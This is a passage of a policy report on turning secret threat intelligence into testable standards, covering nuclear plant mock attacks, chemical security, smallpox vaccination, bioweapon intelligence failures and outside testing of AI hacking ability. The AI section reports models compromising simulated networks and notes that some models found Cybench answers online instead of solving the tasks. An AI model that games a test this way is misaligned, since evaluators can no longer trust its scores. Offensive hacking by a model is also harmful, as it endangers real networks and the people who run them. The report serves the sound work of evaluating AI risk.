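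In 2017, when one state retired its paperless voting machines, its technology director had a team try to break into a few of them with only the access an ordinary voter would have. The team disabled machines and did enough damage to cast doubt on a result. The director shared the findings with two other states that used similar machines. That same year, hackers at a conference found weaknesses in five kinds of voting machine without any intelligence about Russia.

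DHS later objected that hackers at such conferences got their results partly because they had long physical access, which a real election would not allow. The objection was reasonable and relied on public knowledge of how polling places work. The state's test had already addressed it by limiting the team to what a voter could do.

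## Can secret intelligence be turned into a standard that others can test against?

Since 1977, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses commercial reactors, has set a design basis threat, which describes the number, training, weapons and tactics of the attackers that a nuclear facility must be able to defend against. The NRC relies partly on classified intelligence to write this description, but the guards who have to stop the attackers work for private companies and do not need to see the intelligence.

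### From intelligence report to mock attack

GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes how the NRC revised the threat in April 2003, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The process had six steps:

1. NRC staff read the intelligence. The NRC collects none itself, so its threat assessment staff use secure databases and reports from other agencies.
2. The staff decide which abilities are relevant. They drop those that only a foreign army is likely to have. For the rest, they ask which groups have shown the ability, how often, in what sort of country, and how easily others could get the equipment.
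3. The commissioners who head the NRC vote on the staff's recommendations and can change them.
4. The NRC describes the threat at two levels of detail. The public regulation mentions several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider. Plant owners receive the exact numbers and weapons as "safeguards information", a protected category of unclassified material.
5. Each owner writes a security plan, and once the NRC has approved it, hires the guards and builds the barriers it calls for.
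6. A mock attack tests the result.

The fourth step resembles a tearline, since it removes the sources and keeps what the recipient needs. But a tearline is usually a warning, while the design basis threat is a specification. A security manager who knows how many attackers to expect, and with what equipment, can decide how many guards to hire without knowing which terrorist cell the NRC had in mind.

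The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes how the mock attacks work. Inspectors walk around the site, play through attacks on a model of it, and write scenarios aimed at possible weak points. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command help them. A team of mock attackers then tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor's core or its used fuel. Both sides use simulated weapons, and a separate group of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

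The NRC carried out 18 of these inspections in 2025, 17 at power plants and one at a facility that processes nuclear fuel. It planned two exercises at each, but canceled three because of bad weather and a lapse in government funding. The guards' performance was effective in 30 of the 33 exercises that took place, marginal in one and ineffective in two. "Marginal" means that the attackers reached some of their targets but not a full set. From 2018 to 2025, the guards' performance was ineffective in eight exercises, with no more than two in any year.

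Plants did much worse before 2001. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that mock attackers won at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, or 47%. In 2025, two exercises, or 6%, were ineffective, but this rate is not directly comparable because it counts exercises instead of plants. If the two failures happened at different sites, 11% of the sites inspected that year failed at least once. That is still a large improvement, and the NRC had made the hypothetical attackers stronger in the meantime.

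The NRC rated every ineffective exercise since 2018 as having "very low" security significance, the lowest of its four grades. It does not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the failures were trivial or the grading was lenient.

Since 2007 the design basis threat has also included cyberattacks, and the NRC inspects plants' defences against them separately. Those inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The NRC expects the number to fall as the plants' cybersecurity programmes mature.

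GAO's staff watched three mock-attack inspections at two sites while preparing the 2006 review. At one plant, the attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises and may have reached their targets in two. The NRC could not confirm that the plant's defences worked, so it required new equipment at once and scheduled another inspection, which the plant passed after its owner spent $37 million over the next six months. The written threat had given the owner a definite standard to meet, and the first inspection showed that the plant did not meet it.

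The tests also had flaws that could be noticed without any intelligence about terrorists. A plant employee's gestures during a safety check may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. Some of the referees were volunteers from the plant with no background in security. Plants had 8 to 12 weeks' notice of an inspection. An exercise ended once the guards had stopped the attackers, so the inner defences might never be tested.

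### Who decided how strong the attackers should be?

GAO judged the NRC's process "generally logical and well defined", but was concerned about what happened between the staff's first draft and the final standard. In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to plant owners, the Nuclear Energy Institute (their trade association), other federal agencies and state authorities. The institute objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. It said that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million, plus up to $2 million a year.

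The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed some of the weapons. They kept one that the institute had opposed, because terrorists had used it widely since the 1970s. The commissioners later removed that weapon and one other, both of which the staff considered plausible, and gave no reason in the memorandum recording their decision.

GAO said the process "created the appearance" that the NRC had been guided by what the industry thought was feasible, but it did not claim to have proved that cost drove these changes. Danielle Brian, director of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, went further. She told the House subcommittee that had requested the review that the findings were "shocking" and showed inappropriate industry influence (Brian, in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*).

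The NRC replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and from judgements about which defences were reasonable. It said it had asked for the industry's views during the analysis only because it wanted to move quickly after September 11, and that it had since gone back to finishing the analysis first. GAO wanted a firmer separation between the analysis and industry feedback, and the NRC later told GAO that it had moved responsibility for the feedback to other branches.

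GAO and the NRC did not settle whether the commissioners needed written criteria. GAO recommended that the commissioners write down how they decide what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop. The NRC answered that detailed criteria could restrict the commissioners too much and that their voting records already explained their reasons. GAO had read those records and found that commissioners had used different criteria, with some stressing cost and others practicality.

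The Energy Department faces similar dangers at sites where an attacker might try to release radioactive material, and it has its own design basis threat for those sites. Its officials used intelligence similar to the NRC's on the size of terrorist cells and vehicle bombs, but their list included weapons that the NRC had left out. This difference suggests that the NRC's standard did not come from intelligence alone.

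GAO found that intelligence specific to nuclear plants was "very limited", so NRC staff had to extrapolate from attacks on other kinds of targets, mostly abroad. Some of their evidence, such as the sizes of past vehicle bombs, was public. Intelligence officials did not contradict the NRC's conclusions, but stressed how uncertain they were.

This weakens the premise that the decisive facts are secret. For nuclear plants, intelligence suggested a range of plausible attackers, and officials chose a point within that range based on what companies could reasonably do. A state could have made that choice, and outsiders could have debated it if the NRC had published its criteria.

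### Chemical plants: a federal formula and a state rule

Congress gave DHS a related job in 2006 by authorising what became the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. A company that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to fill in an online questionnaire. DHS put the answers through a formula and placed the riskiest sites in four tiers, with stricter requirements for the higher ones. The list of chemicals and the security standards were public, but parts of the formula were not, so a company could not work out or check its own tier.

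Checking DHS's risk model for chemical sites would have been useful. In 2011 DHS told several hundred sites that it had used a faulty model to assign them to risk tiers. GAO reported in 2013 that the formula counted deaths and injuries but not economic damage, and treated all sites as equally vulnerable. The formula used threat information for only about a tenth of the tiered sites. The federal government's special knowledge of terrorists made no difference to the ranking of the other nine-tenths, which DHS had listed mainly because someone might steal their chemicals.

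The companies' own answers were another weak point. GAO estimated in 2015 that 44% of the sites that could release a toxic cloud had misreported how far it might spread. DHS brought in outside experts to review the formula and replaced it in 2016.

The programme ended on July 28, 2023, when its legal authority expired after Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote to extend it. About 3,200 high-risk sites no longer had to follow the federal standards. DHS also stopped checking people with access to those sites against the government's terrorist watchlist. That check did depend on secret information, and neither a company nor a state could carry it out alone.

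In November 2005, before there was a federal programme, New Jersey ordered about 140 chemical plants to assess how vulnerable they were to attack and to follow good security practice. Plants with the most dangerous substances also had to consider whether they could use a safer chemical or process, or keep less of the substance on site. In 2008 the state made this review a permanent requirement for all plants covered by its law on toxic catastrophes, passed after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India.

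New Jersey needed no federal threat files for this because its rules are based on the harm a plant could cause. A smaller tank of toxic gas endangers fewer neighbours whether a terrorist or a faulty valve causes the leak. The rules therefore address the harm per successful attack in the earlier risk estimate, not the number of attackers. However, the state could not tell which plants, if any, a terrorist group was watching, and although companies had to study safer methods, they could decide that these were not feasible.

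DHS's first proposal for the federal programme, in 2006, would have let the programme override stricter state rules. New Jersey's politicians objected, and in 2007 Congress allowed states to set stricter rules unless these directly conflicted with the federal ones. When the federal programme lapsed in 2023, New Jersey's rules stayed in force. With a broader override, the state might have had to rebuild them.

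### What outsiders could challenge in court

States and local groups have also asked courts to review how the NRC deals with terrorism, mainly under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions and to involve the public.

The first case concerned Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast whose owner wanted to store used fuel on the site. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the NRC to study the effects of a terrorist attack on the storage facility. The NRC refused, arguing among other things that nobody could quantify the chance of an attack and that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security matters.

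In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both arguments. The judges reasoned that an agency can study likely kinds of attack and their effects without knowing the exact probability, as the NRC already did for its design basis threat. Secrecy might justify a more limited procedure, but it did not excuse the NRC from making the study or explain why the NRC would not listen to information that members of the public wanted to contribute.

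The ruling on probability matters for AI too, since an evaluator can likewise measure uplift without knowing how many groups intend to attack.

New Jersey lost a similar case over Oyster Creek, a nuclear plant whose license the NRC had renewed for 20 years. In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), the state argued that the environmental review should have covered an attack from the air. The Third Circuit decided that relicensing the plant was not closely enough connected to the effects of a terrorist attack, and added that the NRC had already dealt with those effects in its environmental statements. The decision did not rest on access to secret analysis.

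Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) pointed out that the appeals courts now disagreed. The NRC continued to study terrorism in environmental reviews only where the Ninth Circuit's ruling bound it, so Californians could expect such an analysis but New Jersey residents could not. The Energy Department chose to include deliberate attacks in its environmental reviews nationwide.

The California group won the study, in which NRC staff concluded in 2007 that an attack on the fuel store would have no significant environmental effect. The staff published their conclusions and dose estimates but withheld the attack scenarios and supporting data. The group asked to examine these in a closed hearing. The NRC refused, though it provided a list of the documents and its legal grounds for withholding them.

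In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit sided with the NRC. It held that no law required a closed hearing and that the NRC could reasonably decide that the risks of one outweighed the benefits, even though the group's lawyer and technical expert may already have had the right clearances. The NRC still had to consider the group's evidence. The court was satisfied that it had, because staff had assured the commissioners that the group's scenario did not change their conclusion. The group could therefore contribute to the analysis, but had to trust the NRC's account of how it used that contribution.

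A third dispute was over the design basis threat itself. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to revise it and consider 12 factors, including threats from the air, but the NRC left air attacks out of its 2007 rule. New York and two public interest groups sued. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges accepted that private guards could not reasonably fight off an aircraft and that the NRC could rely on other federal agencies to do so.

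All three judges agreed that the NRC could use non-public information in writing the rule, but Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on air attacks. He wrote that the NRC had cited reassuring engineering studies, but that the studies in the court record, some commissioned by the NRC itself, contradicted them. The public record was enough to raise a serious doubt but not to resolve it.

### Who runs the test, and how quickly the standard changes

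The NRC is now handing much of the testing to the plants. In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum of April 2, the commissioners decided that after the current three-year cycle the NRC will only observe one exercise that each plant runs itself. This went further than the staff's proposal, which Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) describes as two exercises and a larger role for owners in writing the scenarios. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reported that even the staff's plan would have cut the yearly inspection time for mock attacks from 287 hours to between 149 and 170.

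The NRC says the new approach focuses on learning from exercises and correcting weaknesses, and it has promised to adjust its oversight promptly if performance declines. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long campaigned for tougher rules, considers the change legally dubious because Congress passed a law in 2005 requiring NRC-run tests. The industry had proposed much the same change before September 11. David Orrik, who then led the NRC's test team, called that proposal a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

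GAO's findings give Lyman's worry some support, since information leaked and referees lacked training even when the NRC was in charge. An owner that chooses the scenario, the mock attackers and the referees has more chances to make the test easy. But plants already run their own exercises every year, and these can reveal real weaknesses.

Both the plants and independent testers can run tests because the threat is written down at a level that people outside the intelligence agencies can use. In principle, anyone the NRC trusts with safeguards information could run the exercise and reach a similar result. The standard itself does not prevent a plant from assessing its own security, so the rules have to specify who does the testing.

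A threat standard for AI could take a similar form. The six attributes in Zhang's attacker profiles, such as prior knowledge, equipment, money and time, are close to what the NRC specifies. An evaluator given such a profile could recruit people who match it and measure how much a model helps them, without knowing which real group it describes. This standard would be easier to check than the classified threshold that Executive Order 14409 uses for AI models' cyber capabilities.

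The nuclear model gives less reason to think that a standard can be kept up to date. NRC staff review the threat every six months, but the NRC made its main revisions in 1994, after a truck bomb at the World Trade Center and an intrusion at a nuclear plant; in 2003, after September 11; and in 2007, on instructions from Congress. After the 2003 revision, the commissioners wanted a period of "regulatory stability" so that plants could adjust.

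Owners need that time when they have to move concrete barriers. But a profile of a novice attacker could go out of date each time a better AI model is released, because the model changes what a novice can do. Standard setters would need to revise an AI standard much more often, and much of their evidence would come from testing the models rather than from intelligence about attackers.

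## How reliable has secret intelligence on biological threats been, and who could use it?

A threat standard can be no more reliable than the intelligence behind it. The NRC had little intelligence specific to nuclear plants, and American agencies have made large errors about biological weapons. They underestimated a vast Soviet programme, overlooked a Japanese cult that was trying to kill thousands of people, and described an Iraqi programme that did not exist. Federal officials have also struggled to get doctors, nurses and local health departments to act on secret judgements about biological threats, most visibly in 2003.

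### A vaccination campaign without a full explanation

On December 13, 2002, President George W. Bush announced a campaign to vaccinate Americans against smallpox, a disease eradicated more than 20 years earlier. Officials feared that terrorists or a hostile state had the virus and might release it. They planned to offer the vaccine to 500,000 people in health care and public health, then to as many as 10 million health and emergency workers, and finally to members of the public who insisted on it. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 people had taken it, under 8% of the first target.

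The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had asked the Institute of Medicine, a non-profit adviser to the government, to convene an expert committee on the smallpox vaccination campaign. The committee's final report, *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), links the low turnout to secrecy and poor explanation. The people who had to carry out the campaign could not see the national security assessment behind it, and many remained sceptical and did not volunteer.

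Bush had said the government had no information that a release was imminent, but CDC at first asked states to carry out the vaccinations within 30 days. Health workers had to weigh the vaccine's known and sometimes serious side effects against a threat that officials described only as low but not zero.

An example with invented numbers shows why that was too vague. Suppose the vaccine kills one recipient in a million, and that in an attack it would save the life of one hospital worker in 1,000. The vaccine is then worth the risk only if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 1,000. "Low but not zero" could mean 1 in 100, which would justify vaccination, or 1 in 100,000, which would not. The worker needed to know whether the chance was above 1 in 1,000, but not how the CIA had learned of the threat.

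Hospitals made their own guesses about the smallpox threat. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, the president of one large health system worried that "there was evidence that we didn't have", perhaps that somebody had made a weapon. A university health system decided to vaccinate only if a case of smallpox appeared anywhere in the world, state or federal officials reported a serious risk, or someone found the virus outside the two laboratories authorised to keep it. Months after the campaign began, the association of state health officials was still asking for the reasons behind it, and the Institute's committee knew of no answer.

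Federal health officials may not have known the reasons either. The committee could not tell whether CDC's leaders had seen the underlying intelligence but could not disclose it, or had never received it. The government's panel of vaccine experts had first recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people. It later raised this to 500,000 by assuming about 100 people at each of some 5,100 hospitals, which its chair called a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. Nobody published a similar justification for the 10 million figure.

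Security clearances would have helped only a little, because cleared state officials could not have briefed nurses and the government was not going to clear 500,000 health workers. The health workers needed a tearline (a version of the intelligence they could read without a clearance), or at least a public estimate of the odds.

Secrecy was not the only cause of the low turnout. The campaign began without an adequate plan to compensate people the vaccine harmed, and Congress did not pass one until April 2003. Vaccinations fell steeply that April and May, after reports of heart complications and the announced end of major combat in Iraq. The committee relied on testimony, surveys and press reports, and nobody measured how many people refused for each reason. But surveys in 2002 had found that most health workers would accept the vaccine if their employers chose them for a response team, so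 health workers were not generally opposed when the campaign began.

The campaign also took staff from other work. In a March 2003 survey, 79% of local health agencies said the campaign had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. When investigators in Iraq found no evidence of smallpox that September, federal officials neither updated the threat assessment nor explained why the policy remained in place.

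### What the agencies got wrong

| Biological weapons programme | What US agencies believed | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1970s and 1980s | An illegal programme existed | It was far larger, with much of it inside civilian institutes |
| Iraq, 2002 | Iraq had weapons and mobile facilities to make more | Investigators found no stockpiles and no such facilities |
| Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, before the 2001 war | The group had made limited progress | It was further along than analysts had thought |
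| Libya, before 2003 | Libya wanted weapons and was doing small-scale research | Nobody has confirmed this |
| Aum Shinrikyo, before March 1995 | No agency saw the cult as dangerous | It had repeatedly tried to use biological weapons |

The Soviet case includes one clear success for US intelligence. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while US agencies blamed an accident at a military laboratory. Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The team's findings, published in 1994, showed that the agencies had been right.

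They were much less successful at judging the programme's size. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain and described a network of supposedly civilian laboratories working on weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the same network, reached the United States in 1992. Western governments learned the scale of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, mainly from these two defectors.

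The agencies made the opposite mistake on Iraq. Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out why. The WMD Commission (2005) told the president that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study* traces nearly all the reporting on Iraq's mobile biological facilities to one person, codenamed Curveball, who made up his account. Defense Department officials did not check the source, and CIA analysts gave his claims too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. Some CIA officers had serious doubts by late 2002, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove questionable claims from his speech to the United Nations. Readers of the president's daily briefing could also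 mistake several reports from one source for independent confirmation.

The commission had full access to the secret documents and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. It did not blame them for suspecting Saddam Hussein, who had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before. After the 1991 Gulf War the agencies had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought, and that error made them slow to accept signs of innocence. Analysts came to treat missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something.

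People outside the US government had evidence against the claim before the war. On March 7, 2003, Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, reported that inspections of possible mobile production facilities had found no evidence of banned activity. His inspectors had no secret informant inside Iraq, but could visit the sites.

The agencies do better on some weapons than others. They correctly identified the nuclear equipment Libya had bought, largely by spying on the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. They did less well on Libya's chemical and biological work, partly because satellites and other technical methods reveal little about it, according to the WMD Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations*. The 11 findings on Iran and North Korea are classified in that list, but the Arms Control Association, a non-profit group, reported that the commission considered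 intelligence on those countries not much better.

### How outsiders learned why Aum Shinrikyo failed

On March 20, 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Senate investigators estimated that the cult had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide and more than $1 billion in assets. It had recruited scientists and opened offices abroad, including one in the United States.

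No US intelligence or law enforcement agency had considered the Aum Shinrikyo cult dangerous. A counterterrorism officer quoted in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) said that its members "simply were not on anybody's radar screen". The investigators thought the agencies were concentrating on governments that wanted weapons of mass destruction.

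Other people had noticed warning signs. Some American companies became suspicious about why the cult wanted their products, and some sales fell through, though other companies asked too few questions. In 1993, neighbours of a cult building in Tokyo complained about a foul smell. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. An intelligence agency's count of dangerous groups in 1994 would have left out the cult, which was then the group closest to a mass attack.

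The best public account of the cult's biological work came from outside government, more than a decade later. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began interviewing imprisoned members in 2008 with the Japanese government's help and money from a private foundation. His team published its study in English in 2011 and revised it the next year. According to Philipp Bleek, who worked on the project's early stages, apparently nobody had questioned the key members in any detail about biological weapons before these interviews, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical attacks that had killed people.

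Interviews lasted an hour at most, the prison allowed no recordings, and only two of the researchers spoke Japanese. The head of the biological programme refused to talk. Many of those interviewed were under sentence of death, and their memories sometimes conflicted. In *オウム真理教*, the Japanese version of the revised study, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) corrected their earlier conclusion about the scale of the cult's chemical production. Officials from the FBI and the US intelligence agencies had commented on the draft in a personal capacity, so the team had some inside help.

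The team concluded that Aum's biological programme had failed, while its chemical programme had gone further than the subway attack revealed. A few senior members did most of the work, which protected the secret but cut them off from people with the right skills. The leader also gave authority to people poorly placed to judge technical progress. Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", which the head of the programme, trained in a different branch of microbiology, lacked. The leader's lieutenants also exaggerated their progress to please him, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Even occasional police attention set the work back several times.

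Bleek finds this history both reassuring and worrying. Aum failed despite having money, some trained scientists and years to work, but it failed partly through carelessness that a better-organised group might avoid. Danzig and colleagues emphasise that the cult kept trying after repeated failures and eventually made a chemical weapon that killed people. Fox News' *Study* quotes their rule of thumb that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years.

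The study covers one very unusual group, and the obstacles it describes are not secret. Ten years earlier, Rosenau (2001) had argued in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that Aum's failure showed that mass-casualty bioterrorism was harder than many people claimed. Several prominent Americans had predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to an outline from the University of Maryland.

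Aum's history suggests which kinds of help from AI would make a difference. The cult could not consult outside experts without risking exposure, but a group can question an AI model without recruiting anyone. Uplift trials are needed to test whether written advice can replace practical skill.

Danzig and colleagues found it hard to reconstruct the programme even with 15 years of hindsight and the help of former leaders. Assessing it at the time would have been far harder, so they advised governments not to expect too much from intelligence on other groups.

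### Turning secret judgements into a risk ranking

In 2004 President Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats, and DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 disease agents and toxins to help officials decide which defences to fund, such as new vaccines and drugs.

DHS used an event tree, a diagram that divides an attack into steps, with a branch for each possible outcome, such as the police stopping the attackers or failing to. DHS multiplied the probabilities along each path, as in Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, and then used a computer model to estimate the deaths. It asked experts, including people from the intelligence agencies, how likely terrorists were to make each choice.

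The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Its main objection was that the event tree treated terrorists' choices as chance events, like storms, even though an attacker may respond to defences by looking for a gap in them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists would choose agent A in 80% of attacks and agent B in 20%, and that an attack would kill 1,000 people with A and 800 with B, for an average of 960. If the government stockpiles a vaccine that cuts deaths from an attack with A to 100, an event tree that keeps the 80/20 split gives a new average of 240, which is 75% lower. But if the attackers hear about the vaccine and switch to B, every attack kills 800 people, which is only 17% lower. The committee wanted DHS to use models in which terrorists respond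 to defences.

The committee also objected that DHS reported each agent's share of the total risk but not the size of the total. An agent with 30% of the risk could be responsible for three expected deaths a year or 3,000. The committee found the model too complicated for the quality of the data and wanted DHS to document it well enough for other scientists to check. It advised DHS not to use the assessment for decisions until it had fixed these problems.

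The critique counts against the premise that federal bodies use classified intelligence well. The flaw was in the mathematics, which specialists in decision analysis could assess without secret information about terrorists. DHS kept producing new editions of the assessment, but they are classified, so outsiders can't easily judge how far the department followed the advice.

### BioWatch and the meaning of an alarm

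DHS started BioWatch in 2003 to detect a biological attack before people fell ill. Devices in more than 30 metropolitan areas drew air through filters, which staff took to public health laboratories for testing. The detectors were federal, but when a test was positive, state and local health officers had to help decide whether to wait or to act, for example by closing a station or giving antibiotics to thousands of people.

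A positive BioWatch test meant that the laboratory had found genetic material matching a dangerous microbe. It did not show that the microbe was alive, that anybody had released it or that anyone had breathed it in. Related microbes live naturally in soil. GAO reported in 2015 that BioWatch had produced 149 positive results from 2003 to 2014, none of them linked to an attack, and that DHS lacked reliable information about how well the system could detect an attack. The Los Angeles Times had reported in 2012 that health officials had never ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicines because of a BioWatch result.

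Secret intelligence about intent could have helped local officials considerably here. The 149 results come to about 12 a year. Suppose a real attack happens once every 50 years in the cities covered, and the detectors would catch half of them. The system would find one real attack per century among about 1,200 false alarms, so a health officer who ignored an alarm would almost always be right. If intelligence showed that an attack was a hundred times more likely than usual that year, about one alarm in 13 would be real, and the officer might order antibiotics. The federal government could pass on the warning in a tearline.

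Curveball shows the danger of relying on this kind of warning. If the warning came from a fabricator, the officer might treat thousands of healthy people for an attack that never happened. An official who passes one on would therefore need to say how confident the agencies are and whether their reports come from more than one source.

### What secret work can supply

Government laboratories can study dangerous agents that a private evaluator could not safely or legally handle. After the anthrax letters of 2001, DHS set up a high-security centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland to study biological threats and help the FBI analyse evidence from attacks. This work can supply classified results for checking AI models' answers, and outsiders have no good substitute for them.

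A laboratory result can still mislead someone who applies it to the wrong question. American contractors built a copy of the mobile biological facility that Curveball described and found that "it works", according to a passage in the Silberman-Robb report discussed in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* The test may have been sound, but it could not show that Iraq had built such a facility.

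Intelligence agencies also have better access to hostile states. A private evaluator cannot recruit a defector, intercept a foreign ministry's messages or order satellite photographs of a closed military site. The State Department has published its judgement that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, but not most of the evidence for it. State health departments can use that judgement in planning but have to take it on trust.

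Secret warnings are most useful to people who have already decided how they would respond. The university health system that held off on vaccinating its staff in 2003 had made a warning of serious risk one of its three conditions for starting. It could have acted on such a warning without reading the intelligence, as long as it trusted the officials who sent it.

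## Can outsiders measure how much AI helps with cyberattacks, including attacks on infrastructure?

An evaluator can test whether an AI model can break into a computer network by building one and letting the model try. If the model gets in, no classified information would change that result. Nobody can safely test a biological attack this way, so cyberattacks are probably the national-security danger that organisations outside government are best placed to assess.

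Outsiders still have to build a realistic target, get access to the newest models and keep the test from harming real people. In 2026 these have been bigger obstacles than government secrecy. Tests of attacks on power stations and waterworks are much rarer than tests on office networks, and many of the facts they lack belong to the companies that run the plants.

### Ways to test hacking ability

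| Method | What happens | How the evaluator grades it | Does it need classified information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model answers exam questions about computer security | Compares the answers with a key | Rarely, since most of the subject is public |
| Hacking contests | The model looks for a hidden piece of data, called a flag, on a deliberately weak system | Checks the flag | No |
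| Real software flaws | The model looks for flaws in software that people use, or tries to exploit known ones | Runs the exploit | No |
| Simulated networks, or "cyber ranges" | The model attacks many connected machines over many steps | Counts the steps completed | No, though experienced defenders can make the network more realistic |
| Uplift trials | People attempt the same tasks with and without AI | Compares their success rates | No |

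An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not allow. An evaluator can run it to see whether it works, and a computer can often do this check in seconds.

Evaluators keep some tests private so that the answers don't end up in the data companies use to train new models. A university can do this just as well as an intelligence agency can.

A model can submit the correct answer to a hacking challenge without doing any hacking. CAISI examined how models solved the 40 tasks in Cybench, a set of such challenges, and identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had found the answer online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. Because these answers were correct, only someone who read the transcripts, the records of what the models did, could tell how the models got them. An outside evaluator therefore needs the transcripts as well as the scores.

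The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose early on to focus on practical tests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a 2025 talk, explains that the institute often had only a short time with a model before its release. The institute largely skipped graded questions, commissioned its own hacking contests, and later built simulated networks.

Contests have since become too easy for the best models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level contest tasks in April 2026, and no model had solved any of them a year earlier. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that companies and research groups were moving to more realistic tests because the older ones no longer measured what new models could do.

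### Simulated company networks

AISI is a useful comparison for American outsiders, but it is a government body. It reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, so it would be well placed to get classified knowledge if these tests required it.

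One of AISI's cyber ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small company in 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

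The network was an easy target. It had a route for the attacker to find, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The result therefore shows that Mythos Preview could take over a small, badly protected network once it had a way in. Many real companies have networks like this, but a bank would not.

In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same range. Moonshot planned to release K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking when it came out. K3 finished the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts,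 while the best American models had finished it in 6 or 7.

The two institutes also tested K3 on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser and records how far it gets towards taking control. K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

CAISI puts results like these on a single scale, where a model 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). CAISI's estimate for K3 is less certain than its estimates for other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

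The published method for testing K3 does not depend on classified material, although one of the testers belongs to the US government. A university with enough computing power could run ExploitBench itself, and could have found, as the two institutes did, that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks. This matters because criminals often use models of this kind. The NCSC attributed a recent rise in AI-assisted attacks largely to free hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

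### The hardest range

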